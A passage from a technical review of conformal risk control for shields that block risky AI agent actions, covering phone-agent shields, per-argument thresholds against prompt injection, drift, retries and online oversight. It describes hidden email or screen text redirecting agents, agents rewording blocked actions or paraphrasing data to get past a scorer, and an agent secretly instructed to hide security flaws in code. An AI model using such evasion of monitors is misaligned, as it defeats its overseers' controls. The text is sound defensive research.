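The bound applies to the share of all proposals that are both harmful and executed. With α = 1%, 10 of every 1,000 proposals may be harmful and executed. If the shield executes only 200 of them, the harm rate among executed actions can be 5%. In general,

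harm rate among executed actions = harm rate among all proposals / share executed.

The risk limit δ and the risk budget α therefore aren't interchangeable. A company that wants at most 1% of executed actions to be harmful and expects to execute a fifth of all proposals needs a risk budget of about 0.2%.

A shield can even meet the budget without making the executed actions any safer. Suppose the storage agent's score is a random number. The rule still lets three of the ten harmful actions pass, and it executes about 36% of all actions. Harmful executed actions fall to 0.2% of all proposals, which meets the budget. But 0.5% of the executed actions are harmful, the same as without a shield, because the score is unrelated to harm.

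It would be better to control the rate of harm among executed actions directly, but the proof doesn't carry over. It relies on a lower threshold being the safer choice, and this rate can fall when the threshold rises. If a strict threshold lets through 20 actions, one of them harmful, the rate is 5%. If a looser one lets through 180 more, all harmless, the rate drops to 0.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can rise or fall as the threshold rises, the rule may leave average harm close to its maximum, whatever the budget.

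*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps. First, a loss that only moves in one direction makes the rule stable, meaning roughly that leaving out one case doesn't make the result worse. Second, stability gives the guarantee. A rule for the harm rate among executed actions could therefore have a similar guarantee if someone showed by other means that it was stable. The alternative is a high-confidence test of each threshold, which takes more data.

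### CORA, a conformal shield for phone agents

CORA applies the conformal rule to an agent that taps, types and swipes on a phone. It scores the proposed action with AutoGLM-Phone, a nine-billion-parameter vision-language model that takes as input the user's goal, the screen, the recent steps and the action itself. A small added layer converts the model's output into a number from 0 to 1.

Feng and colleagues trained this scorer on 1,588 steps, aiming for half of them to be harmful, and weighted harmful steps three times as heavily as harmless ones. These choices help the scorer detect rare harm but probably make its scores much too high in ordinary use, where harmful steps are rare. A fixed 1% limit on such scores would be meaningless, but the conformal rule can still use them.

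When CORA blocks an action, a second model explains the danger and chooses whether to stop the task, ask the user to confirm or tell the agent to reconsider. In one test, the agent was about to tap a button that buys an app immediately, and CORA prompted the user to confirm first. Both models receive the user's original goal separately from the text on the screen, which they treat as evidence and never as instructions. The shield increased the average step time from 20.5 to 21.4 seconds.

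The guarantee is correct because the original proof, which uses τ′, covers this rule. The shorter proof in the paper's appendix has an error. It equates the new action's expected loss with the average loss over all *n* + 1 actions at the chosen threshold, but the rule computes that threshold from only the past actions, so the new action is not interchangeable with them.

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on their own benchmark, Phone-Harm. Half of its 300 tasks are harmless. The other 150 cover 29 apps and are divided equally among harmful requests from the user, screen text meant to redirect the agent, and plausible mistakes by the agent. The table compares CORA with other safeguards for the AutoGLM agent on the harmful half. Feng and colleagues call the measure in the last column the goal achievement rate.

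| Safeguard | Harmful executed steps, share of all steps | Share of executed steps | "Goal achievement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.44% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 4.30% | 7.51% | 45.45% |
| Keyword rules | 24.37% | 22.59% | 47.47% |
| Another model as critic | 4.30% | 7.97% | 46.46% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.80% |

The shielded agent did slightly more harm than the unshielded one on the measure that the conformal rule controls (the first column). It did better in the other two columns, but those are hard to interpret.

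The appendix defines goal achievement as the share of steps executed. The rise from 44% to 80% therefore means that more steps ran, and it doesn't measure how often the agent finished its task. It is also strange that an unshielded agent would execute only 44% of its steps, unless it often stopped by itself.

The figures don't fit the definitions either. Dividing the first column by the last should give the middle one, but for the unshielded agent the result is 8.1%, not 6.42%. For the keyword rules, the harm rate among executed steps is lower than the rate among all steps, which is impossible. All five goal-achievement figures are exact multiples of 1/99, so they may be fractions of 99 tasks instead of fractions of steps.

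The harm rate with the keyword rules was almost seven times the rate without them. A filter that only blocks actions can't add harmful steps to the same runs, so the runs or the counting must have differed. This makes small differences between the other rows unreliable too.

Another benchmark, AndroidWorld, measures task completion directly. On 20 harmless tasks, the AutoGLM agent finished six without CORA and eight with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CORA stopped only 0.42% of steps on the harmless half of Phone-Harm, but it flagged more than half of the safe cases on MobileRisk.

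### Whether CORA kept to its budget

The paper explains α = 1% as a guarantee that, on average, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Its formula divides the number of harmful executed actions by the number of all proposed actions, so this reading is correct only if the shield executes everything. At the 80% execution rate reported for CORA, a 1% limit allows 1.25% of executed actions to be harmful. The difference is small for a permissive shield but serious for a strict one.

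Feng and colleagues tested the rule on 1,075 held-out steps with a harm budget of α = 5%, and it set the threshold at 0.952. The shield then executed 89.95% of steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and executed, which is well within the budget. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it would have executed 85.77% of steps, with a harm rate of 0.56%. The conformal rule therefore allowed about four times as much harm and executed about four percentage points more of the steps. It always selects the largest threshold the budget allows, whether or not the extra steps are worth the added risk. A company should compare harm and execution rates across the full range of thresholds before adopting the one the rule selects.

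A separate comparison tested the second model at the same threshold. The executed-harm rate was 5.67%, over the budget, and 93.30% of steps ran. A likely reason is that the second model released some of the actions that the threshold had blocked. If so, nearly every released step was harmful, because the extra 3.35 percentage points of executed steps brought 3.25 points of extra harm. The conformal bound covers only actions that pass the threshold, so a component that can overrule a block has to be part of the score, or the company has to calibrate the two together.

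### Separate budgets for the parts of a tool call

An average over all actions can hide a dangerous kind of action, and the same problem occurs inside a single tool call. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, an agent paying an invoice may take the amount from an email, but hidden text in the email must not change the account that receives the money.

They sort the arguments of a call into roles, such as target (a recipient or an account), credential, command and content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes an argument against the user's intent. In their data, about 12% of arguments were targets. If a company allows violations in 1% of all arguments and every violation is in a target, about 8% of targets (1%/0.12) could be violations.

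This happened in tests on recorded runs of agents under attack. With GPT-4o on one benchmark and an overall budget of 10%, violations got through in 10.5% of target arguments. On another benchmark, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but every attacked target got through.

Rahman and colleagues' remedy is to apply the conformal rule to each role separately, with its own threshold and budget. Each role needs enough labelled cases, because the smallest budget it can meet is 1/(*n*ᵣ + 1), where *n*ᵣ is the number of labelled arguments with that role. The target role had between 145 and 531, depending on the model, which is enough for a 1% budget. The credential role never had more than 22, so they pooled credentials with targets and commands. The guarantee covers only the pool as a whole, and the risk for credentials could still be higher than the pool's average.

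The storage company has the same problem if only 100 of its 2,000 labelled actions are deletions, because it then can't set a budget below about 1% for deletions alone. A 0.2% budget would require 499 labelled deletions, which staff could get by checking deletions first.

Separate thresholds made the recorded agents safe at a considerable cost.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless arguments blocked or changed | Tasks completed |
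|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% |
| Fixed threshold for each argument | 2.1% | 6.6% | 32.3% |
| Conformal threshold for each role | 0.0% | 30.6% | 25.2% |

The completion figures apply when the system replaces a blocked argument with a trusted value. If it rejects the whole call instead, the conformal version completes 9.9% of tasks. These figures are estimates from recorded runs, so they leave out anything the agent might have done after a block.

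A company that can tolerate a few successful attacks might prefer the fixed threshold, at least while conditions stay the same. The conformal thresholds also kept the violation rate far below their budget. With a 1% budget for targets, the rate was at most 0.3% for each of the six models. Thresholds that used more of the budget would presumably have let the agents complete more tasks.

The rule counts every argument as a separate case, but one malicious email may cause two wrong recipients in the same run. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the high-confidence version of their guarantee too optimistic, and they recommend calibrating on whole runs when runs often contain several arguments with the same role.

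### When no threshold can work

Even with a perfect score, a shield must sometimes block too many actions to be useful. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies how many outputs a system must withhold to keep the error rate among the rest below a limit. For a shield, this is the share of actions it must block so that at most a share α of the executed ones are harmful.

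Let μ be the base rate and *p* the share of actions that the shield executes. At most α*p* of all actions may be harmful and executed. The remaining harmful actions must be among those blocked, which are a share 1 − *p*. So μ ≤ α*p* + (1 − *p*), which gives

share blocked ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

If 20% of an agent's proposals are harmful and at most 1% of the proposals the shield allows may be harmful, the shield has to block at least 19.2% of all proposals. Only a safer agent can lower this minimum without raising the limit, since it does not depend on the statistical method, the amount of data or the quality of the score.

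Kotte tested the idea on text tasks, such as finding names in news articles, answering questions and filling in structured records. On one set of news articles, a 72-billion-parameter model had an average error of 24%, so it had to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% limit. A 3-billion-parameter model had an average error of 42% and had to withhold at least 35.6%. On one set of open questions, the models' average error was 80%, and no threshold passed even with a 20% limit.

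Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, data set, score and limit, with limits from 5% to 20%. The simplest statistical bound certified a threshold in 51 of them and the best one in 80. The minimum doesn't explain all the failures. Some happen because the search starts with the strictest threshold that releases at least 20 outputs and stops at the first failure. With only 20 outputs, the simplest bound adds 27 percentage points to the observed error rate, so it fails at every limit even if all 20 are correct. Under that bound, a combination could pass only if its strictest threshold released many outputs.

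Kotte's bounds control the error rate among released outputs, so they show how much data the storage company would need for the same kind of guarantee. Suppose the company wants 90% confidence that at most 1% of executed actions are harmful, and it has seen no harmful ones.

| Bound | Harmless executed actions needed |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, which ignores how much outcomes vary | about 15,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the observed variation | 700 |
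| Betting, which multiplies up evidence case by case | at least 463 |
| Clopper–Pearson, for yes/no outcomes only | 230 |

The last figure applies here because harm is a yes/no outcome, though it doesn't come from Kotte's comparison. It holds for a single threshold chosen in advance, not for one found by searching for the best.

When harm is rare, the minimum share of actions a shield must block is small. If 0.5% of the storage agent's actions are harmful and the limit among executed actions is 0.2%, the shield has to block at least 0.3% of them. With a perfect score, it would block seven of the 2,000 actions, all harmful. With a random score, the harm rate among executed actions stays at 0.5% at every threshold, so the shield would have to block everything. For yes/no harm, the share it must block between 0.3% and 100% depends entirely on how well the score ranks the actions.

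### What a better score still buys

In the storage example, a 0.2% budget lets three harmful actions pass, whichever score the shield uses. If 600 of the 1,990 harmless actions score above the harmful action with the fourth-lowest score, the shield blocks 30% of harmless actions. If a better score puts only 40 harmless actions above that point, the shield blocks 2% with the same guarantee.

Rahman and colleagues measured this with attacks whose wording never appeared directly in the text the agent read. At a target budget of 2%, they kept violations at or below 0.06% with every detector they tried.

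| Detector | Discrimination | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap, with the attacker's exact words removed | 0.39 | 84% |
| Similarity to untrusted text minus similarity to the user's request | 0.74 | 77% |
| Comparison with a run that had no attack | 0.76 | 38% |

The last detector needs information that a company wouldn't have while the agent is working, so it only shows what a better score could achieve. The discrimination score is a poor guide to false alarms, since it rose by only 0.02 between the last two rows while the share of harmless arguments affected fell by half. The discrimination score averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, but the conformal threshold depends on the few harmful cases with the lowest scores.

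CORA's results show a similar gain from giving the scorer better information. When Feng and colleagues stopped separating the user's goal from the text on the screen, the threshold had to drop from 0.952 to 0.378 to stay within the 5% budget. The harm rate still rose from 2.42% to 4.19%, and the shield executed no more steps than before.

Calibration matters less directly. Platt scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the conformal rule blocks exactly the same actions after it.

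A calibrated estimate does help with decisions about single calls, because a 0.2% average can include much riskier actions near the threshold. In the storage example, the third harmful action scored 0.15 and the threshold was just below 0.22. If 99 harmless actions scored in that range, about 1% of the actions there are harmful, five times the budget. A company with a separate limit for each call would have to block those actions, and it can't identify them from the conformal threshold alone.

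Calibrating each kind of action separately can also reduce false alarms, because it changes how actions of different kinds rank against each other. Suppose all ten harmful actions are deletions, and the fourth-lowest of them has a score of 10%. The scorer also gives more than 10% to 400 harmless reads, because the files have sensitive-looking names, and to 20 harmless deletions. With a 0.2% budget, the shield has to block all 420 harmless actions. If the company first uses older outcomes to correct reads and deletions separately, every read gets an estimate close to zero and passes. The shield still blocks the same seven harmful deletions, and the false alarms fall from 420 to 20. The guarantee holds as long as the calibration set contains none of the older outcomes.

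## Keeping the bound when tasks, agents or steps change

Calibrated estimates and conformal thresholds reflect the conditions under which a company collected its outcomes. Suppose the storage company set its threshold during a year of routine work, then gives the agent a large clean-up project or replaces the agent's model. The shield's bound may no longer hold, even though the shield hasn't changed.

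### A new mix of actions

Suppose 1,900 of the company's 2,000 labelled actions were reads and 100 were deletions, and all ten harmful actions were deletions. With a risk budget of 0.2%, the conformal rule let three harmful deletions through, or 3% of all deletions. In the clean-up project, half of the actions are deletions. If each deletion is as risky as before, about 1.5% of all actions will be harmful deletions that get through, more than seven times the budget.

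Statisticians call this covariate shift: the mix of cases changes, but the risk of each case stays the same. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to adapt conformal prediction to it, and the same correction works for a risk budget. Each past action gets a weight *w*, which is how many times more common such actions are under the new conditions. Deletions went from 5% of actions to 50%, so each has a weight of 10. Reads went from 95% to 50%, so each has a weight of 0.53. The company then picks the largest threshold for which

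(total weight of harmful actions that pass + *w*ₙ) / (total weight of all past actions + *w*ₙ) ≤ α,

where *w*ₙ is the weight of the action that now awaits a decision.

For a deletion, the left side is at least 10/2,010, or about 0.5%, even if no harmful action passes. No threshold meets the 0.2% budget, so the shield blocks every deletion. The old data contain too few deletions for a project with so many. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², is 380, so the 2,000 weighted actions carry only about as much information as 380 unweighted ones.

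The company could find these weights by counting because only the kind of action mattered. Real risk depends on many details, such as a file's age or the wording of the request, and the weights have to reflect all of them. A classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones can estimate the weights, but the guarantee assumes they are exact. If the company expects 30% of actions to be deletions and the true share is 50%, it gives each deletion a weight of 6 instead of 10 and underestimates the harm by 40%.

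A new tool has no ratio, because the old data contain no calls to it, so the company would have to divide by zero. Reweighting also can't detect a change in the risk itself. If the clean-up project's files are on a server without a trash folder, each deletion is more dangerous than the old outcomes suggest, however the company weights them.

The most reliable remedy is to label actions from the new conditions and reset the threshold. Rahman and colleagues set separate thresholds for the parts of a tool call and tested them under eight changed conditions, including unfamiliar tools and other models. Their thresholds stayed within budget every time, compared with 61% of the time for a fixed threshold. But they claim a guarantee only after recalibration, and their thresholds were strict enough to keep risk well below the limit.

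### Drift in documents and tools

Conditions can also change gradually, as when a company's documents go out of date or a service starts to return worse results. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) proposes a method for agents that look up documents, call tools and write an answer. Each step gets a risk score *S* from 0 to 1, and the whole run gets the score 1 − ∏(1 − *S*). If the run's score is above a threshold, the system intervenes, for example by asking a person to take over. To allow for drift, the system gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current one when it sets the threshold.

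Similarity is easier to measure than a ratio of probabilities, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Opoku and Banahene have to assume that runs with similar descriptions have similar risks. The bound then becomes α + *L* × *D*, where *D* is the distance between the weighted past runs and the current ones, and *L* is how fast risk can change with distance.

In one test, the company's conditions became harder partway through, with worse document search, noisier tools and more tasks that needed tools. The target was to accept a failed run at most 8% of the time.

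| What the threshold uses | Failed runs accepted | Runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 11.1% | 76.7% |
| Whole run, no adjustment for drift | 0.4% | 87.0% |
| Whole run, similar runs count more | 0.3% | 88.2% |
| The same, with a correction for small effective samples | 0.2% | 90.4% |

Most of the improvement came from scoring the whole run. The threshold that ignored drift also met the target easily, probably because worse searches and tools raised the risk scores too, so more runs crossed the threshold. Drift that raised the risk without raising the scores would be more dangerous. The runs were simulated, and the system intervened in about nine of ten, so the test is weak evidence about a shield that must let most runs proceed.

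Opoku and Banahene also calculated the bound. Its safety margin for drift and limited data had a median of 67.5 percentage points after the change, although only 0.3% of runs were accepted failures. They treat a large margin as a warning to collect new runs or intervene more often. The margin can be large even without drift, because the part for limited data is √(ln(*m*/η) / (2*n*)), where *m* is the number of thresholds tried, η the allowed chance of error and *n* the effective sample size. With 100 thresholds and 95% confidence, this part alone exceeds the storage company's 0.2% budget until *n* reaches about 950,000.

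### When a blocked agent tries again

The shield itself can change what the agent proposes. Many guardrails tell a blocked agent to revise its action, and the revised action may be just as dangerous but get a better score. This happened in the household run with the kettle and the live power strip, where the gate blocked the pouring once, then allowed it on a later attempt while the strip was still live.

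Suppose half of an agent's situations are safe, with a 1% risk of a violation, and half are dangerous, with a 20% risk. The scorer classifies 90% of each kind correctly, and the shield blocks actions in situations classified as dangerous. On the first try, 90% of the safe actions pass, and so do 10% of the dangerous ones. One in ten executed actions is therefore dangerous, and the risk of a violation per executed action is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

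Suppose the agent can reword a blocked action and resubmit it, and that rewording leaves the real risk unchanged while the scorer's errors are independent across variants. If each variant of a dangerous action has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Nearly every safe action also passes within ten variants.

| Variants allowed | Situations in which an action runs | Risk of an executed action | Violations per 1,000 situations |
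|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.9% | 14.5 |
| 3 | 63.5% | 5.1% | 32.1 |
| 10 | 82.6% | 8.5% | 70.1 |
| No shield | 100% | 10.5% | 105 |

With one try, the shield prevents 86% of the violations. With ten, it prevents a third.

A company that measures harm per proposal may not notice that the number of violations has risen almost fivefold. The agent now makes 3.8 proposals per situation on average, so the share of proposals that are harmful and executed rises only from 1.5% to 1.8%. Both figures would meet a risk budget of 2% per proposal.

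Independent errors are the worst case in this example. If the scorer gives every variant of a call the same verdict, the risk stays at 2.9%. An agent that learns why the shield blocked it could raise the risk above the table's values by removing whatever the scorer flagged without making the action safer. It could also bring the risk below them by proposing a safer action, which is the purpose of allowing a retry.

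The company can remove the effect by applying the first verdict to all variants of a call. The 10% of safe actions that the scorer misjudges then stay blocked until a person reviews them. If the company wants to keep the retries, it should count harm per situation and calibrate on runs in which the agent could retry. The bound then holds only while the agent behaves as it did in those runs. It does not cover an opponent who adapts to the shield, because the new runs are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs.

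### When the agent learns from its own record

Over months, the company may also retrain the agent on its past runs. Because the shield affects what happens in those runs, it also affects what the next agent proposes. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this kind of loop. The method starts from an old agent whose risk the company already accepts and limits how far a new agent may depart from it.

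The method caps the new agent's probability for each action at β times the old agent's, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In this invented example, two agents must deal with an old folder, and β is 2.

| Action | Old agent | New agent | New agent, limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 70% | 30% | 48.4% |
| Move to trash | 29% | 30% | 48.4% |
| Delete permanently | 1% | 40% | 3.2% |

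If 5% of permanent deletions are violations and the other actions are harmless, the risk is 0.05% for the old agent, 2% for the new one and 0.16% for the limited one.

The limit can work like a shield that allows retries. The program draws an action from the new agent. It always accepts archiving and moving to trash, but accepts a permanent deletion only 5% of the time. After a rejection, it draws again. The calculation already includes these redraws, unlike in the retry example, so the deletion rate is 3.2% instead of 2%.

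The company doesn't know the 5% in advance, so it has to choose β from the old agent's recorded outcomes:

1. Start with a β so small that the limited agent behaves exactly like the old one.
2. Weight each recorded action by how much more often the limited agent would take it. At β = 2, a permanent deletion has a weight of 3.2.
3. Add up the weights of the harmful actions, plus the largest weight that the next action could have, as if it were certain to do harm. Divide by the total weight.
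4. If the result is within the risk budget, raise β and repeat. Otherwise, keep the last β that passed.

Suppose the company has 10,000 recorded actions from the old agent, including 100 permanent deletions, five of which were harmful. At β = 2, the result is 6 × 3.2 / 10,003, or 0.19%. With a 0.2% budget, the search stops at a β just above 2.

The search moves upward because a company that took the highest β that looked safe, whether or not all lower values did, would tend to choose one whose risk the data happened to understate. Prinster and colleagues require all lower values to pass too. They prove that the average violation rate is then at most α plus a term that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one record were replaced.

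The company can use the method only if it can compute how likely each agent was to produce a given action. For a language model, this requires the probabilities of the tokens in the call. A company that rents its model may not have access to these, and it can't compute them for an old model that the provider has withdrawn. Many different commands can also perform the same deletion, so the ratio for one command may have little to do with how often each agent deletes things. The guarantee also assumes that the tasks don't change, so a clean-up project would need a separate correction.

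The experiments used far larger risk budgets than a shield could accept. In one, a small language model designed sequences that had to satisfy fixed rules, as a stand-in for designing proteins. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Budgets above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. None of the experiments involved an agent that calls tools.

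Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, address two further weaknesses. First, the exact weights depend on every possible order of the past actions, which means 3.6 million orders for ten actions, and the original paper's theorem doesn't cover its practical shortcut. Second, the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of records, as in ordinary conformal risk control. Guo and colleagues compute the weights with a faster approximation and add a margin for the worst underestimate among all the candidate policies. On a breast-cancer task that began with only 50 labelled cases, the new weights, without the margin, kept the average share of missed cancers under a 4% limit from the start. But the high-confidence guarantee is exact only in the limit of many rounds, and it requires every agent to give every action at least some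 minimum probability, which a language model with an endless number of possible calls can't do.

### Harm from harmless steps

A threshold applied to each call separately can't limit harm that arises only from a combination of calls. In an example from *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a private certificate, copies one field into a note and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. Each step is routine, but together they leak the field.

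Yu and colleagues calibrate on whole runs. They replay each recorded run at every possible threshold, stop it just before the first action that scores too high, and check whether the actions up to that point caused harm. Conformal risk control then picks the largest threshold that keeps the share of harmful runs within the budget. The guarantee requires only that whole runs be exchangeable, so the steps within a run may depend on one another in any way.

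Harm done before the system stops an agent still counts, which matters for agents that take actions. Opoku and Banahene count any run in which the system intervenes as harmless. That is reasonable for an agent that only answers questions, but a storage agent may have destroyed a folder in step 3 by the time the system stops it in step 10.

Measuring harm per action can hide how many runs go wrong. If 13% of runs contain one leak in 50 actions, only 0.26% of the actions are leaks, so a shield with a budget of 1% per action can let every leak through. Yu and colleagues found the same effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses hidden text to try to redirect an agent. A threshold calibrated on harm per action stayed within its budget, but at three of the four settings shown, the share of runs that caused harm was the same as with no shield (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%).

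Calibrating on runs uses up data quickly, because each run counts as only one example. If the storage company's 2,000 labelled actions come from 40 tasks of 50 actions, the smallest budget it can set per task is 1/41, or about 2.4%. The score for a whole run can also be high just because the run is long. With Opoku and Banahene's formula, 50 steps that each score 0.02 give the run a score of 0.64, while a short run with a single step at 0.5 scores 0.5, so the threshold would stop the long, routine run first.

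The scorer also needs the relevant history. If its input is only the outgoing email, a leak and a harmless message may get the same score, and the shield has to treat them alike. If 10% of such emails are leaks and the budget is 1%, the shield can let through only one in ten, whether harmless or not.

Yu and colleagues therefore trace which earlier records a proposed action depends on, such as the certificate and the note, and give only those to the scorer. On AgentDojo, with two 14-billion-parameter models, this roughly halved the number of records the scorer received at budgets of 5% and 10%, and the agents completed more tasks than when the scorer received the full history. But a random selection of the same size worked almost as well. This is probably because the scorer raises its risk estimate whenever its input includes private data, even data unrelated to the proposed action, so a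 shorter history causes fewer false alarms.

The tracing did help in artificial tests designed to include misleading history. All the shields stopped every leak, but only the one that traced dependencies avoided stopping harmless work in both sets of tests. That shield finds a dependency through shared file identifiers or exact copies of text. When the experimenters removed both, leaks got through as often as with no shield. An agent that paraphrased the certificate might also get past this shield.

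Replaying old runs gives the right answer only if the shield's sole effect is to block an action and end the run. If the shield warns the agent or lets it try again, the agent's later actions may differ from the recorded ones. Yu and colleagues point out that a company with such a shield has to collect new runs with the shield in place.

### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

All these methods set the threshold before use. Conformal Decision Theory, from Lekeufack and colleagues' 2024 paper, changes it during use. Let λ be how cautious the system is, ℓ the harm after an action (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) and α the target rate. After every action,

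new λ = old λ + *k*(ℓ − α),

where *k* sets the size of the steps. With a 1% target, a violation raises λ by 0.99*k*, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01*k*. One violation therefore takes 99 harmless actions to undo.

This limits the long-run rate without any assumption about the order or source of the cases. The net rise in λ, divided by *k*, equals the number of violations minus α times the number of actions. And λ can't rise forever. Above some level, which can be called λ*, the agent takes only a safe default action, no violations occur, and λ falls again. If λ starts at λ₀ (no higher than λ* + *k*), the violation rate after *T* actions is at most

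α + ((λ* − λ₀)/*k* + 1) / *T*.

If (λ* − λ₀)/*k* is 10 and the target is 1%, this is 12% after 100 actions and 1.11% after 10,000.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the rule to language-model agents in a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight. The agent proposes several actions and rates its preference for each. Weaker models score the actions, and an action gets a penalty for every point by which its scores differ from those of a safe default. The system picks the action for which preference minus λ times the penalty is highest.

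They tested it on 300 real software issues. For each issue, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough solution. In half of the cases, on average, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough solution. Ten smaller models reviewed the code, each with only four random files from the project as context.

| Target for flawed solutions | Flawed solutions used | Issues solved |
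|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The measured rates are close to the targets, as the theory predicts. But at the 5% target, the system solved seven more issues than the minimal solutions did and used 15 solutions with a hidden flaw. The rule doesn't assess whether that trade-off is worthwhile. It keeps loosening as long as no violations occur, so it tends to use up whatever rate of harm the company permits.

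For frequent, small harms, this can be what the company wants. If the storage agent sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder and a colleague needs a minute to fix it, a few mistakes a week are an acceptable way to find the right level of caution. Permanent losses are different. With a target of 0.02%, the rule relaxes for about 5,000 harmless actions to offset each loss, and the only sign that it has relaxed too far is another lost folder. If the harm is the loss of the company's entire storage, there is no long run after the first violation in which to average it out. Overman and Bayati write that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

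The rule also requires feedback on what happened. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) calls this a tacit assumption in its own use of the method on robots. Overman and Bayati prove that a feedback delay of up to *d* actions adds *d*/*T* to the bound. If the storage agent takes 200 actions a day and the company checks for permanent loss after 30 days, *d* is 6,000, and after a year of use the delay still adds about 8 percentage points to a 1% target.

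### Bounds that hold at every moment

A bound on the long-run failure rate allows a cluster of failures at the start. Similarly, if the company recalibrates every week with fresh data and each new threshold has a 5% chance of being too high, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the year's 52 thresholds is too high.

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) derives a stricter rule for a calibration set that keeps growing. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every threshold it ever produces keeps the risk within the budget. For a 0.2% budget, the company needs about 3,600 labelled actions before the rule allows anything to run, compared with about 1,500 for a single threshold at the same confidence. The rule assumes that conditions stay the same, or that the company knows the exact ratio between new and old ones.

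Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, allow the model and its scores to change during use. In their example, a hospital retrains its own medical chatbot every week and may release at most 5% of answers that fail an automatic check of dosages and guidelines.

The method keeps an imaginary stake for each of 15 possible thresholds, starting at 1. The stake grows a little each time an answer that the threshold would release passes the check, and shrinks much more each time one fails. If the threshold's true failure rate were at or above the budget, the stake would not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reached 1/η would be at most η. A stake of 20 is therefore evidence at the 95% level, whenever it occurs. Because there are 15 thresholds, the method requires a stake of about 490. It uses the most permissive threshold whose stake has reached this level and releases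 nothing if none has.

In tests on eight sets of medical, legal, financial and other questions, the failure rate among released answers never went over the budget in 480 runs. Khosravi and Huo then put the questions in deliberately difficult orders, such as a run of easy questions before the hard ones. Their method again stayed within the budget in all 160 runs, while ordinary conformal risk control went over it in 36. But their method released no answers in nine of the 16 settings, which contradicts their claim that it both keeps to the budget and releases answers in every setting.

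The budgets in these experiments were 5% or more. Under the paper's betting formula, a threshold needs about 2,200 passed answers without a failure to qualify for a 5% budget, and about 61,000 for a 1% budget. With the largest bets the formula permits, the 1% budget would require about 1,200.

The method also requires checking whether the answers it holds back would have passed, because a threshold has to build up its stake before the method can release anything. A hospital can check an answer against its dosage rules without showing it to anyone. The storage company can find out what a blocked deletion would have done only by carrying it out in a copy of the storage system and waiting 30 days for the copy's trash folder to empty.
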